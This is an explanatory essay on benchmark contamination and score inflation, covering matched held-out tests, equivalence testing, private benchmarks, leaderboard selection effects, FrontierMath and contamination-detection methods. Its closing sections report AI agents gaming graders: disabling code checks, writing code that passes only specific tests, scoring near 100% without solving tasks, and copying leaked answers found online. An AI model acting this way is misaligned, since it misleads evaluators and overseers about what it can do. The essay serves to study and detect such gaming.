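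The human distinguishability test resembles the odd-one-out exercise for GSM1k, but the judges first study ten labelled items from each set. They then see groups of three items, two old and one new, and must pick the new one. Guessing would succeed a third of the time, so if people do better, the new items have a visible peculiarity, such as a recurring topic or an unnatural phrase left over from repeated editing.

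For the prediction accuracy test, the researchers train BERT, a small language model that Google released in 2018, to label items as old or new. They train it on four fifths of each set and test it on the remaining fifth, rotating until every item has been tested. Accuracy well above 50% means that something in the text distinguishes the new items from the old, possibly a detail too slight for people to notice. Haimes and colleagues found that matching the number of answer options was especially helpful for passing this test. A failure shows that the match is incomplete, but not that the new items are harder, since the classifier could have picked up a harmless habit of phrasing.

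Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, sets a similar condition for a different method, which looks for signs of contamination in a model's internal activity. Someone who sees only an item's text should do no better than chance at telling which set it comes from. Braun thinks GSM1k meets this condition only approximately, and notes that most benchmarks have no matching test.

The difficulty check is the most directly relevant to the score gap. Models trained only on data from before the public test's release answer both sets of questions, and a statistical test compares their accuracy on the two. These models cannot have learned from the public test, so if they do worse on the new one, it is harder for them. Old models are also weak, so the researchers raised their scores by adding five worked examples or a helpful instruction to the prompt, or by allowing several guesses.

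A new set passes only if none of the four checks shows a difference at the 5% level. GSM1k may not meet this standard. Haimes and colleagues applied two of the checks to its 50 published examples and found differences in semantic similarity. BERT also distinguished the examples from GSM8K slightly but significantly better than chance. However, Zhang and colleagues later corrected their list of examples because an earlier version included questions from an unfinished draft of GSM1k. Haimes and colleagues may have tested some of those draft questions.

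### The misconceptions in TruthfulQA

Haimes and colleagues tested the method on TruthfulQA, which they chose because it is widely used and relevant to safety. A model that repeats common falsehoods can mislead its users, and developers cite TruthfulQA scores as evidence that their models don't do this. However, *Safetywashing* (2024) questions whether truthfulness benchmarks measure anything beyond general capability.

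The team could not match the whole benchmark, because its creators had filtered part of it with a version of GPT-3 that is no longer available. They had written a first batch of questions and discarded those that GPT-3 answered correctly. They then wrote a second batch, modelled on the remaining questions, without this filter. The team therefore matched only the unfiltered questions in the misconceptions category, and called the result Retro-Misconceptions.

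The new set passed all four checks. People picked out the new item in 31.3% of 230 attempts, slightly less often than they would have by guessing, and BERT labelled 53.7% of items correctly. The semantic similarity result was closer to failing, with a p-value of 6.7% on the public set against the cut-off of 5%. The scores of the three older models, GPT-NeoX-20B, Babbage-002 and Davinci-002, differed by 1.3, 1.2 and 3.3 points between the two sets.

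The researchers then tested twenty models released in 2024 or earlier on both sets. They rotated the order of the answer options and asked each question at least five times, continuing until one option had a clear lead. Some models scored as much as 16 points lower on the new questions. GPT-3.5 lost 13.1 points, GPT-4 11.1 and Mistral 7B 8.5. Scores fell for commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic as well as for open models, whereas on GSM1k the leading commercial models showed little drop.

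For a rough comparison, other researchers had earlier hidden one wrong option in each TruthfulQA question and asked models to supply it. GPT-3.5 reproduced the exact text in 10% of cases, GPT-4 in 12% and Mistral 7B in 15%. A model could hardly do this without having seen the benchmark. But GPT-3.5 had the largest gap and Mistral 7B the smallest, so better recall of the test did not go with a larger gap, at least for these three models.

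Haimes and colleagues conclude that any significant gap must come from "evaluation gaming", which they define as any process that raises a benchmark score above a model's practical usefulness. That would follow if the two sets were equivalent. Even then, the gap would not include any advantage from the surface cues described in the last section.

### What passing the checks proves

All four checks assume that the sets are the same and look for evidence that they differ. A check can therefore pass because the sets match or because there was too little data to find a difference. If a model answers about half the questions correctly on each of two 100-question tests, the difference between its scores has a standard error of about 7 points. If one test were 10 points harder, an ordinary significance test would miss the difference about 70% of the time. A smaller set therefore makes the checks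 easier to pass, even though it provides less evidence that the sets match.

Repeated revision adds to the problem because the writers edit the set until the checks stop finding differences. A pass then shows partly that they have removed whatever those checks can detect. A final check with new judges and a classifier not used during the revisions would be more convincing.

An equivalence test, unlike an ordinary significance test, puts the burden of proof on the claim that the two sets match. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) describes the standard form, two one-sided tests, for checking whether a shrunken model is as good as the original. The tester first chooses a margin m, the largest difference that would not matter. The tester then assumes that |Δ| ≥ m, where Δ is the true difference in a reference model's accuracy on the two sets, and looks for evidence that |Δ| is smaller.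 In practice, the sets count as equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for Δ lies between −m and +m, as *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) explains.

Retro-Misconceptions does poorly by this rule. Haimes and colleagues report differences for the older models of 1.3 ± 2.8 points for GPT-NeoX-20B, 1.2 ± 7.4 for Babbage-002 and 3.3 ± 8.0 for Davinci-002. If the ± figures are 95% margins, the sets are equivalent within about 4 points for GPT-NeoX-20B, but only within about 10 for Davinci-002. If they are standard errors, these margins grow to about 6 and 16.5 points, and the second is larger than any gap in the study. If GPT-NeoX-20B is a good guide, a gap of 16 points is still hard to attribute to a difference in difficulty, but a difference in difficulty could easily explain a gap of 5.

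A tester can work out in advance how many questions an equivalence test needs. If a reference model answers a share p of the questions correctly and the sets really are equally hard, the number of questions needed in each set for an 80% chance of passing is about

n = 2p(1 − p)(1.645 + 1.282)² / m²

If a reference model solves around half of the questions, matching two tests to within 5 points takes about 1,700 questions in each, and matching them to within 3 points takes almost 4,800. GSM1k and GSM8K's test set are large enough for a margin of about 6 points at that solve rate. The retro-holdout method could need fewer questions because each new question is based on one in the public test. If a model tends to get both questions in a pair right or both wrong, comparing results pair by pair removes some of the noise.

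The tester should also justify the margin. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used 5 points to compare models within a group because the groups were 30 to 48 points apart. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) used 3 points on a 100-point scale, which is less than the typical disagreement between human raters. For a matched test, the margin should be well below the gap the tester hopes to explain, so a margin of 10 points would be useless for interpreting the 8-point drop on GSM1k. The tester should also set the margin before seeing the results. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, five of ten pairs of models counted as equivalent at the strictest margin, and all ten did when the margin was 50% wider.

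Even a precise result holds only for the people or models who took the test. Haimes and colleagues acknowledge that this is a problem when the test-takers are old models. A primary-school pupil might score the same on an exam covering all of school mathematics and on one that mixes early school mathematics with university material, although the second is much harder for anyone who has finished school. Similarly, older models could score the same on two sets of questions that differ in difficulty for a stronger model.

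Two sets of questions that are equally hard for one model can differ in difficulty for another. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of English and Korean puzzles, used one model, Qwen3.5-27B, to adjust the difficulty of its cipher puzzles. That model then solved 55% of the medium puzzles in English and 53% in Korean, but a DeepSeek model solved 91% and 55%. Two sets of English questions would differ less than two languages do, and each figure comes from only 100 puzzles, but a 36-point difference is far too large to be chance. *NOLLI* also ran equivalence tests on the full benchmark with 12 models, and all 12 passed at a margin of 10 points. Testing many models, including strong ones, is the better approach, but it requires knowing that none of them has seen either set. For an old benchmark, only weak models are certain to be free of contamination. Sets matched on weak models may not match for stronger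 ones, and using weak models to correct a gap in scores carries the same uncertainty.

### Models of 2025 and 2026

The scores on GSM1k and Retro-Misconceptions only cover models up to 2024. For newer models, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) provides a different kind of evidence about GSM8K. It gave four base models, which are pretrained but not tuned, a few solved examples and a test question, and let them keep writing after their answer. Some then produced other questions from the same test, with answers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 0.8% of GSM8K's test items in full, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base 4.4%, Tencent's Hy3-preview-Base 5.1% and Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base 80.1%.

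ERNIE scored 91.2% on GSM8K. If every item it can reproduce counts as wrong, the score falls to 17.2%, but that assumes it could not have solved any of those items without having seen them. A matched test would give a better estimate of how well it solves problems it hasn't seen.

The same study ran two coding agents on 89 programming tasks and on altered versions of them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 75.8% on the originals and 62.5% on the altered versions, and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 83.8% and 68.0%. Some of the drop may be because the alterations made the tasks harder.

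Neither of the older matched tests can fill this gap. Parts of Retro-Misconceptions have been on the web since January 2024, and Haimes and colleagues vouch for its use only with models whose training data ends before then. Zhang and colleagues promised to release GSM1k by June 2025, and Scale AI's *gsm1k* page on the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face now lists a test set of more than 1,000 items. Repeating either comparison on a current model will require new questions.

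## How can a test stay unreleased and still be trusted?

New questions are useful only until developers get hold of them, so anyone who wants to reuse a test on next year's models has to keep it secret. But outsiders then have to trust the results, because they can't check whether the questions make sense, whether the answer key is right, or whether one developer saw the questions before its rivals did.

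### Degrees of secrecy

The least secretive option is to hide only the answers. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes how Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning competitions, gives entrants the test items but withholds the correct labels. If the ferry question were in such a test, everyone could read it, but the organisers would keep the answer, 756, to themselves. This gives little protection against a language-model developer, who can pay someone to solve the questions or have a stronger model do it.

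A benchmark's creators can instead publish some questions and keep the rest. If they choose at random which ones to publish, the two parts match in content and difficulty, apart from chance. Evaluators can then compare a model's scores on the two parts without the elaborate checks described in the last section. This advantage disappears if the creators publish only their easiest or most polished questions as samples.

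A semi-private set is one that a few parties besides the testers have seen, such as a funder or the companies whose models have taken the test. In a fully private set, only the testers have the questions. SEAL, a group of leaderboards run by Scale AI, which also made GSM1k, aims to be fully private. Truong, Wang and colleagues report in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that SEAL uses unpublished questions and can exclude models whose developers may already have received them. AILuminate, a safety benchmark, also has hidden prompts.

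### Questions newer than the model

A tester can avoid secrecy by using only material published after a model's training data ends. LiveCodeBench collects programming problems from contest sites and records their dates, so a tester can select the ones a given model cannot have seen. MathArena runs models on mathematics competitions soon after they take place, and LiveBench regularly adds questions based on recent sources. Anyone can read and check these questions, unlike those in a private set.

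A model's score can depend heavily on when the test problems were published. Truong and colleagues cite a 2023 test in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from the easiest category on the competition site Codeforces, but none of ten recent problems from the same category. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few problems, though the recent ones might have been harder.

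Dated tests have their own weaknesses. The developer usually supplies the cut-off date, and later tuning data may be more recent than the main training data. A new problem may closely resemble an old one, and a model with web access may find the solution online. Difficulty can also change from one year's competition to the next, so lower scores on problems from after the cut-off are hard to interpret unless models with later cut-offs do equally well on both groups of problems. The questions also expire, because once a developer trains a model on data from after the competition, the tester needs newer questions.

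### How a secret test leaks

Running a test can leak it. A hosted model runs on its developer's servers, so the tester has to send every question there in full. After one run, the ferry question is in the company's logs. The logs don't include the answer, but someone can work it out. The question could also enter the training data by accident if the company reuses customers' conversations. Truong and colleagues contrast this with the SAT, an American college entrance exam, whose takers remember too little of it to do much damage.

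*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examines how much a developer can collect this way from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors type a prompt, compare two anonymous models' replies and vote for the better one. A developer that serves its own model receives every prompt the site sends to that model. Developers whose models run on another company's servers often have only the public data, or can ask for 20% of the prompts and votes. When the researchers entered three variants of a model instead of one, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

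People leak questions too. Writers, reviewers and funders may keep copies, and a company that makes tests may also sell training data. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) examines the risks of relying on such private evaluators. Truong and colleagues draw on it to criticise Scale AI for filling both roles. Even if no SEAL question leaks, the training data Scale AI sells may resemble its tests, which would give its customers an advantage over other developers.

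### Keeping questions away from the developer

The simplest remedy is a no-retention agreement, in which the developer promises to delete the tester's queries and not to train on them. The tester can rarely verify that the developer keeps this promise. Such agreements are harder to get for safety tests, because a developer may want to keep the requests that its abuse filters flag, and a test of refusals consists mostly of such requests.

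If the developer has released the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the tester can download them and run the model on its own machines, so the developer never receives the questions. The tester can do the same with a closed system if its developer is willing to hand it over. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has long tested face-recognition software this way. It invites companies to submit their algorithms and runs them on images that it keeps secret, often even after the evaluation has ended. But developers of the leading language models guard their weights closely, and running the largest models takes expensive hardware.

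When neither the developer nor the tester will hand over its secrets, they can use a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer whose contents stay encrypted even to the machine's owner. The developer loads the weights, the tester loads the questions and the scoring program, and only the score comes out. The hardware also signs a record of which program it ran, so each side can check that the other hasn't swapped in a different one. Both still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract data from enclaves. The signed record also doesn't prove that the weights in the enclave are the ones the developer serves to its customers.

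Testers can also limit submissions or regularly replace the questions. Truong and colleagues recommend rotating hidden sets, generating new items and restricting repeated exposure. Rotation limits the damage from a leak, but each new set has to be as difficult as the last, or scores from different years won't be comparable. Rotation also lets testers publish the retired questions, so outsiders can at least check past results.

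### The mathematics of repeated scoring

A hidden set can lose its value even if no question ever leaks, because each published score reveals a little about the answers. Suppose a test has n yes/no questions, and someone who knows nothing about the subject submits random answers. The score will be about 50%, with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n), or 0.8 points for 4,000 questions. Blum and Hardt describe how to turn such guesses into a much higher score:

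1. Submit k sets of random answers and note each score.
2. Keep the sets that scored at least 50%.
3. For each question, submit the answer that most of the kept sets gave.

Each kept set is right slightly more often than chance, by about 0.4/√n on average, and the vote combines these small advantages. When k is well below n, the expected score is roughly

½ + 0.23√(k/n)

With 4,000 questions and 1,000 submissions, this comes to about 61%. Just picking the best of the 1,000 random sets would give less than 53%. In their experiment, Blum and Hardt used 4,000 hidden labels to calculate the leaderboard score and left out another 8,000. The attack raised the score on the 4,000, but accuracy on the 8,000 stayed at about 50% because the submitter had learned nothing about the subject.

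Few developers would do this deliberately, but one who tries many changes to a model and keeps those that raise its score on the hidden test is doing something similar. It is less clear how much this matters in practice, because the √(k/n) growth describes a determined attack rather than ordinary use. Blum and Hardt also examined 1,785 submissions to a real Kaggle competition and found little overfitting, with differences between public and final scores that were within the range of chance.

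Their remedy, the Ladder, reveals less. When a new submission arrives, the organiser compares its score with the entrant's previous best. If it is better by more than a set margin, the organiser publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of that margin. If not, the entrant sees the old score again and learns nothing about small fluctuations. With a margin of 1 point, there can be only about 100 improvements, however many submissions an entrant makes. The worst-case error is then on the order of

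(log(kn)/n)^(1/3)

so it grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. The Ladder also helps explain why ordinary use often does little harm. People who check only whether a new model clearly beats their last one are, in effect, already following its rule.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, give a general reason why revealing less helps. For a model chosen without any knowledge of the hidden test, the probability that its score is off by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2ε²n). If the developer has received b bits of feedback, it could have ended up with at most 2^b different models. The probability that the final model's score is misleading is therefore at most

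2^b × 2e^(−2ε²n)

On a test of 4,000 questions, the chance that a score is wrong by 5 points or more is at most about 4 in a billion if the tester gives no feedback. An exact score carries about 12 bits of information, since it can take any of 4,001 values. After the tester reports two exact scores, the upper limit rises to about 7%. After three it exceeds 100% and so guarantees nothing, though the scores may still do no harm. If the tester instead answers only yes or no to "Is this better than before?", the limit is still only about 0.4% after 20 answers.

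Dwork and colleagues also propose Thresholdout, which compares results on the training data with results on the hidden data. If the two are close, the user learns only that they are close. If they differ, the user gets a figure with random noise added. The hidden set can then support a vast number of checks, as long as only a limited number of them reveal overfitting.

All such limits work only if the organizer knows who is submitting. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that under the Ladder, the amount of hidden data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. A company that can enter many versions of its model under different names has much the same advantage as a participant with many accounts.

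### Private entries on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena seems hard to memorise because visitors keep writing new prompts. It rates models with the Bradley-Terry method, which estimates their strength from wins and losses. On the usual scale, a model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the votes between them. Singh and colleagues found that the site let some developers test several unnamed versions of a model and publish only the best score. They counted 27 private entries from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025, shortly before Meta released Llama 4. Meta's total rises to 43 when its entries on a separate image leaderboard are included.

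This raises scores even if the versions are equally good. Each measured score includes some chance error, and the developer picks the entry with the luckiest error. Writing ŝ for a measured score,

E[max(ŝ₁, …, ŝ_N)] > E[ŝᵢ]

To demonstrate this, the researchers entered the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

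LMArena, which runs the site, disputes much of this. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the two identical copies' margins of error, about 21 points either way, overlap. They do, but a developer who publishes only the best score benefits from this kind of error. If the margins are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. LMArena's estimate is about 11 points for 50 entries after 3,000 votes, and the effect shrinks as new votes come in. The two figures are compatible because more votes per entry mean smaller errors.

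LMArena has a stronger case against the claimed gain of 100 points. That figure came from a simulation, and LMArena says the researchers chose the spread between versions arbitrarily. Singh and colleagues also report the result inconsistently, as about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another.

The two sides also disagree about access. LMArena says its rules for testing unreleased models have been public since March 2024 and that any developer could enter several versions if there was capacity. But it promised to state explicitly in future that developers can enter several versions, which suggests the rules had been unclear. Singh and colleagues also found no private entries from academic labs. Several of the study's researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they say Cohere's experience there prompted the study.

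Developers' access to Arena prompts may matter more than lucky scores. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data. They also tuned a model on mixtures with different shares of this data. Raising the share from none to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 Arena-style prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena objects that a language model judges ArenaHard, whereas people vote on the real site. The experiment still suggests that new prompts can resemble old ones closely enough for training on the old ones to help, but it doesn't establish how much Arena scores would rise.

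LMArena responded to the criticism by promising that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had collected 2,000 new votes. Scoring released models only on new votes would remove the selection effect completely, but it would not help if the tested and released models were different. The leaderboard, now called Arena, addresses this in a policy last updated in April 2026. A developer that wants an early score must confirm in writing that the model it will release is identical to the one tested. If the two turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

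### FrontierMath

FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred original mathematics problems, raised a different question because a developer, OpenAI, had paid for it. The research institute Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024 but disclosed the funding only around the time OpenAI presented its o3 model, which had set a record on the test.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. OpenAI had access to the statements and solutions for all but 50, a holdout set that Epoch was still finalising. OpenAI would receive the statements for those 50 but not the solutions. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. Epoch had also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement.

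Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about the arrangement. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that most had believed only Epoch would use their work. Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu admitted that the institute should have pushed harder to be open with them.

In a discussion under the LessWrong forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. One reader urged Epoch to get this in writing and offered to bet at even odds that OpenAI would refuse. Even if OpenAI kept its promise, it would have an advantage from repeated scoring, because a company that holds the solutions can privately score every new version of its model as many times as it likes and choose the one that does best.

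The holdout reduces that risk, since OpenAI would have to work out the 50 answers itself. But a holdout of 50 problems can detect only a large effect. If a model solves a quarter of the problems, its scores on the 50 held-out problems and the other 250 can differ by about 13 points by chance alone.

The benchmark's secrecy also made its mistakes harder to find. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of these errors were real. The benchmark then had 350 problems, including 50 especially hard ones called Tier 4. Epoch released the corrected version on 12 June. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, or 42% of the original set. Scores rose across the board and the ranking of models stayed broadly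 the same, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of Epoch's posts.

Earlier scores had therefore understated what the models could do, and outsiders had little chance of noticing because only 12 of the 350 problems were public, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. Secrecy was not the only obstacle. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, so few people would have checked them all even if they had been public, and the audit mentioned earlier found a similar share of invalid answers in Humanity's Last Exam, whose questions are mostly public. But anyone who suspects a mistake in a public question can investigate it, while the errors in FrontierMath went uncorrected until Epoch checked.

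### Private content, public design

Truong and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's content private and publishing its design. The content includes the questions and answers, while the design covers what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. Their model is the SAT. The College Board keeps the current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades.

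Truong and colleagues argue for secrecy partly on economic grounds. If a developer knows that mathematics counts for 90% of the score on a test of mathematics and programming, it will concentrate on mathematics. If it knows only that one of the two subjects counts for 90%, it has reason to improve at both. They cite a theoretical result that this kind of uncertainty can work better than any fully transparent rule, provided that the developer dislikes risk and knows more than the tester about its own strengths. They acknowledge that transparency works better under other models of the problem.

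They are less clear about scoring, because they include the rule for marking answers in the content that should stay private but also call for openness about scoring criteria. Publishing the rule seems better, since an outsider who knows neither the questions nor how the tester marks the answers can conclude very little from a score. FrontierMath shows that this is practical, because Epoch publishes the prompt, the code, the limits on computation and a few sample problems, with logs of how models answered them.

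FrontierMath is also the best evidence for the strongest objection to the proposal, which is that outsiders still can't check individual questions. Truong and colleagues raise this objection about SEAL, noting that researchers cannot reproduce its results, study the questions a model got wrong, or confirm that no developer had seen the questions. A description of a test's purpose and methods can be accurate even if a large share of its answer key is wrong.

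An independent auditor could fill part of this gap by checking a random sample of questions under a confidentiality agreement. If 10% of the answers were wrong, a sample of 30 would include at least one wrong answer 96% of the time, so even a small audit could have revealed a problem on FrontierMath's scale. The auditor would have to choose the sample, because the tester might otherwise offer its best questions. The auditor would also need enough expertise to solve the questions. The tester could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the full test before using it. When the tester retires the test and releases the questions, anyone can recompute the fingerprint to confirm that the tester hasn't changed them.

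## When does a lower held-out score show training on the test?

A held-out score below the public score is evidence of training on the test only if other explanations can be ruled out. The gap has to be larger than chance would produce, and larger than the gap for models that never saw the public test. Even then, the model may have found the public test's answers online while taking it, or had more practice with its format.

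### A gap of 6 points

Suppose a model answers 90% of 1,000 public questions correctly and 84% of 1,000 held-out ones. The standard error of the gap is

√(0.90 × 0.10 / 1,000 + 0.84 × 0.16 / 1,000) ≈ 1.5 points

so the 95% interval runs from about 3.1 to 8.9 points, and chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But the held-out questions may be harder. To find out, the tester gives both tests to a reference model, one that has never seen the public test, and its score falls from 85% to 81%. That leaves an excess gap of

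(90 − 84) − (85 − 81) = 2 points

This figure combines four scores, each with its own chance error. If the errors are independent, the figure's 95% interval runs from about −2.4 to 6.4 points. The result doesn't show exposure, because zero lies well inside that range, but an advantage of 5 points would also fit, so exposure can't be ruled out.

The tester can narrow the interval by comparing the two models question by question, because models tend to get the same questions wrong. For each question, the tester records +1 if only the suspected model is right, −1 if only the reference model is right, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. The excess gap is the average of these values on the public test minus their average on the held-out test.

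If the two models' errors were independent, they would disagree on about 220 public questions and 289 held-out ones. Suppose they disagree on only 90 public questions (70 that only the suspected model gets right and 20 that only the reference model does) and 130 held-out ones (80 and 50). The excess gap is still 2 points, but its interval is about a third narrower, from −0.9 to 4.9, and still includes zero. With this much agreement, the tester would need about 4,250 questions in each test for an 80% chance of detecting a true excess of 2 points, compared with about 9,900 if the errors were independent.

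### Correcting for difficulty with ConStat

Subtracting one model's gap from another's assumes that harder questions cost every model the same number of points. This is doubtful, since a model that is already guessing has almost nothing to lose. A single reference model may also have its own peculiar weaknesses. Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, proposed a statistical test that uses many reference models and lets the effect of difficulty vary with ability:

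1. Run the reference models on the public benchmark and on a similar new one. Add an imaginary model that guesses at random.
2. Sort the scores on each benchmark separately, pair the lowest with the lowest, the next with the next, and so on, and fit a smooth curve H through the pairs. The curve converts a score on the new benchmark into the expected score on the public one.
3. Compute the suspected model's excess, δ = S_public − H(S_new).
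4. Repeat the calculation many times with randomly redrawn sets of questions and reference models, to see how much δ varies by chance.

In the paper's example, a model scores 60% on the new benchmark, which corresponds to an expected score of 37% on the public one. The model scores 72% on the public benchmark, so δ, the difference between its actual and expected scores there, is 35 points. The difference between its scores on the two benchmarks is only 12 points, because the new benchmark is easier.

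Dekoninck and colleagues used three kinds of new benchmark: rewordings of the public questions, fresh questions in the same style, and existing benchmarks of the same skill. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the rewordings and the fresh questions. To validate their method, ConStat, they trained two small models on half of a benchmark in many different ways and used the difference in score between the halves as the true effect. With fresh questions, ConStat detected 60 of the 61 resulting models, and its estimates closely followed the true effects. All 61 had trained on test material, so this result doesn't measure how often ConStat would wrongly flag a model that hadn't.

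They then applied it to released models. The table gives some of the results that remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Scores are in percent and effects in points.

| Model | Public benchmark | Compared with | Score | Estimated effect | Lower 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | GSM8K | Fresh questions | 39.0 | 8.3 | 4.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | ARC (school science) | Fresh questions | 69.0 | 6.6 | 3.2 |
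| Llama 2 70B Instruct | HellaSwag (common sense) | Fresh questions | 85.6 | 3.4 | 1.3 |
| Phi-2 | GSM8K | MathQA | 58.9 | 36.4 | 26.5 |
| OLMo 7B Instruct | GSM8K | MathQA | 11.8 | 8.9 | 5.0 |

The Llama 2 result agrees with Meta's report of contamination on HellaSwag. The largest effect in the table, Phi-2's 36 points, is the least convincing. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect that it arises because models can write out their reasoning on GSM8K but must choose an option immediately on MathQA. A small model trained to reason in steps would do badly on MathQA even if it had never seen GSM8K.

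Their definition of contamination is also broader than the usual one, covering any score that is too high compared with a similar benchmark, whatever the cause. The three best 7-billion-parameter models on a popular public leaderboard in May 2024 each had an excess of about 9 points on GSM8K. The researchers think selection could explain this, because the leaderboard listed thousands of models and people often chose settings based on benchmark scores. A model with an excess caused by selection counts as contaminated even if it never trained on a test question.

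ConStat's estimates depend on its reference models. If those models also trained on the public test, the curve includes part of the advantage from that training, and δ is too small. Dekoninck and colleagues tested each reference model against the others and removed Mistral 7B, but kept two Llama models that they thought were probably contaminated. Keeping contaminated models makes false accusations less likely but increases the chance of missing a model that trained on the test. The strongest current models pose another problem because they may score higher than every reference model, outside the range of the data used to fit the curve.

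### Practice and prompt format

Reference models are usually older than the suspected model, and newer models have had more training on common test formats. This training raises both scores if the benchmark and the held-out test share a format, but if their formats differ, it can create a gap that looks like memorisation.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, who found that newer models had a large lead on MMLU, tested how much format matters. They used ARC and HellaSwag, which testers then usually scored by comparing the probabilities a model gave to the text of each answer. The newer models showed no unexplained lead under this scoring. When the researchers rewrote the questions in MMLU's style, with lettered options, the lead appeared. Only the format had changed, so the newer models had probably become better at multiple-choice tests in general. A tester can check for this by running both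 tests in several formats and reading a sample of answers that the automatic scorer marked wrong.

Another check is to give every model the same practice before the test, which is how Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues removed the lead on MMLU. They confirmed that this works by giving some older models extra practice, which recreated the lead, and then training all the older models on the same material, which removed it. But the result depends on the practice material. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) trained one small model on 1,000 examples from each of four collections, and its score on 500 MATH problems varied by more than 16 points.

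Wang and Heckel instead propose training models on the test questions themselves with reinforcement learning. The model first trains on one solved example to learn the format. It then answers each test question several times and receives a reward for matching its own most common answer, so the procedure needs no answer key. In published results, versions of Qwen2.5-Math 7B that other researchers had tuned for reasoning scored an average of 27 points higher than the original. After all the models went through this procedure, the gap almost disappeared, though versions trained on answers from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 kept some advantage.

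Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains reflect familiarity with the task and not better reasoning. Their evidence doesn't fully separate the two, because the procedure is itself reinforcement learning on mathematics and may have taught the original model what the tuned versions had already learned. Their results do show that a lead of this size can disappear after modest extra training, so such a lead is poor evidence of either superior ability or memorised answers.

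### Answers found online during the test

A model with web access can look up the answers to a public test without having trained on them. The held-out answers aren't online, so the model will score lower on the held-out test, just as it would if it had memorised the public answers.

Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, measured this by checking whether three search agents from the company Perplexity retrieved copies of the tests from Hugging Face. The agents found copies for about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, about 1% of those in SimpleQA (a test of short factual questions), and 1.9% to 4.2% of those in GPQA (a graduate-level science test). In one case, an agent worked out a wrong answer, found the official one in a copy of the test, and gave that instead.

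The agents might find copies of easy questions more often, so higher accuracy on these questions doesn't prove that the copies helped. The researchers therefore blocked Hugging Face and reran the same questions, and accuracy fell by about 15 points. These questions make up only 3.4% of Humanity's Last Exam, so the drop changes the total score by about half a point. That is enough to reorder closely ranked models but too small to explain a 6-point gap.

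The true effect could be larger, because Han and colleagues identified copies only by web address, and test questions also appear in papers and blogs. Limiting the search to pages from before each benchmark's release lowered scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA, although the date filter was imperfect and could also have removed legitimate sources. Canary strings offered little protection, because some people had removed them before uploading copies. Agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, so the figures for Perplexity's agents may not apply to others. All the runs date from mid-2025.

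The simplest check is to turn off web access for both tests. If the test is meant to measure research skills, the tester can instead block known copies of the questions and search the logs for their text.

### Exploiting the scoring program

Many newer benchmarks give an agent a computer and a task, such as fixing a bug, and use a program to check whether it succeeded. An agent can sometimes pass that program's check without doing the task. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, calls this "grader gaming". In its evaluations, some models disabled checks in the code or wrote code that worked only for the specific tests. CAISI uses "solution contamination" for cases in which a model gets the answer from elsewhere, such as an online walkthrough for a hacking challenge or a newer version of the code.

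Buntz (2026) reports in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* that an agent from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, scored essentially 100% on six of the eight benchmarks, about 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld, without solving a single task. The team's paper, *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), extended the audit to ten benchmarks and found 219 flaws. Repairs cut the share of exploitable tasks from nearly all to under 10% on four benchmarks whose basic design was sound.

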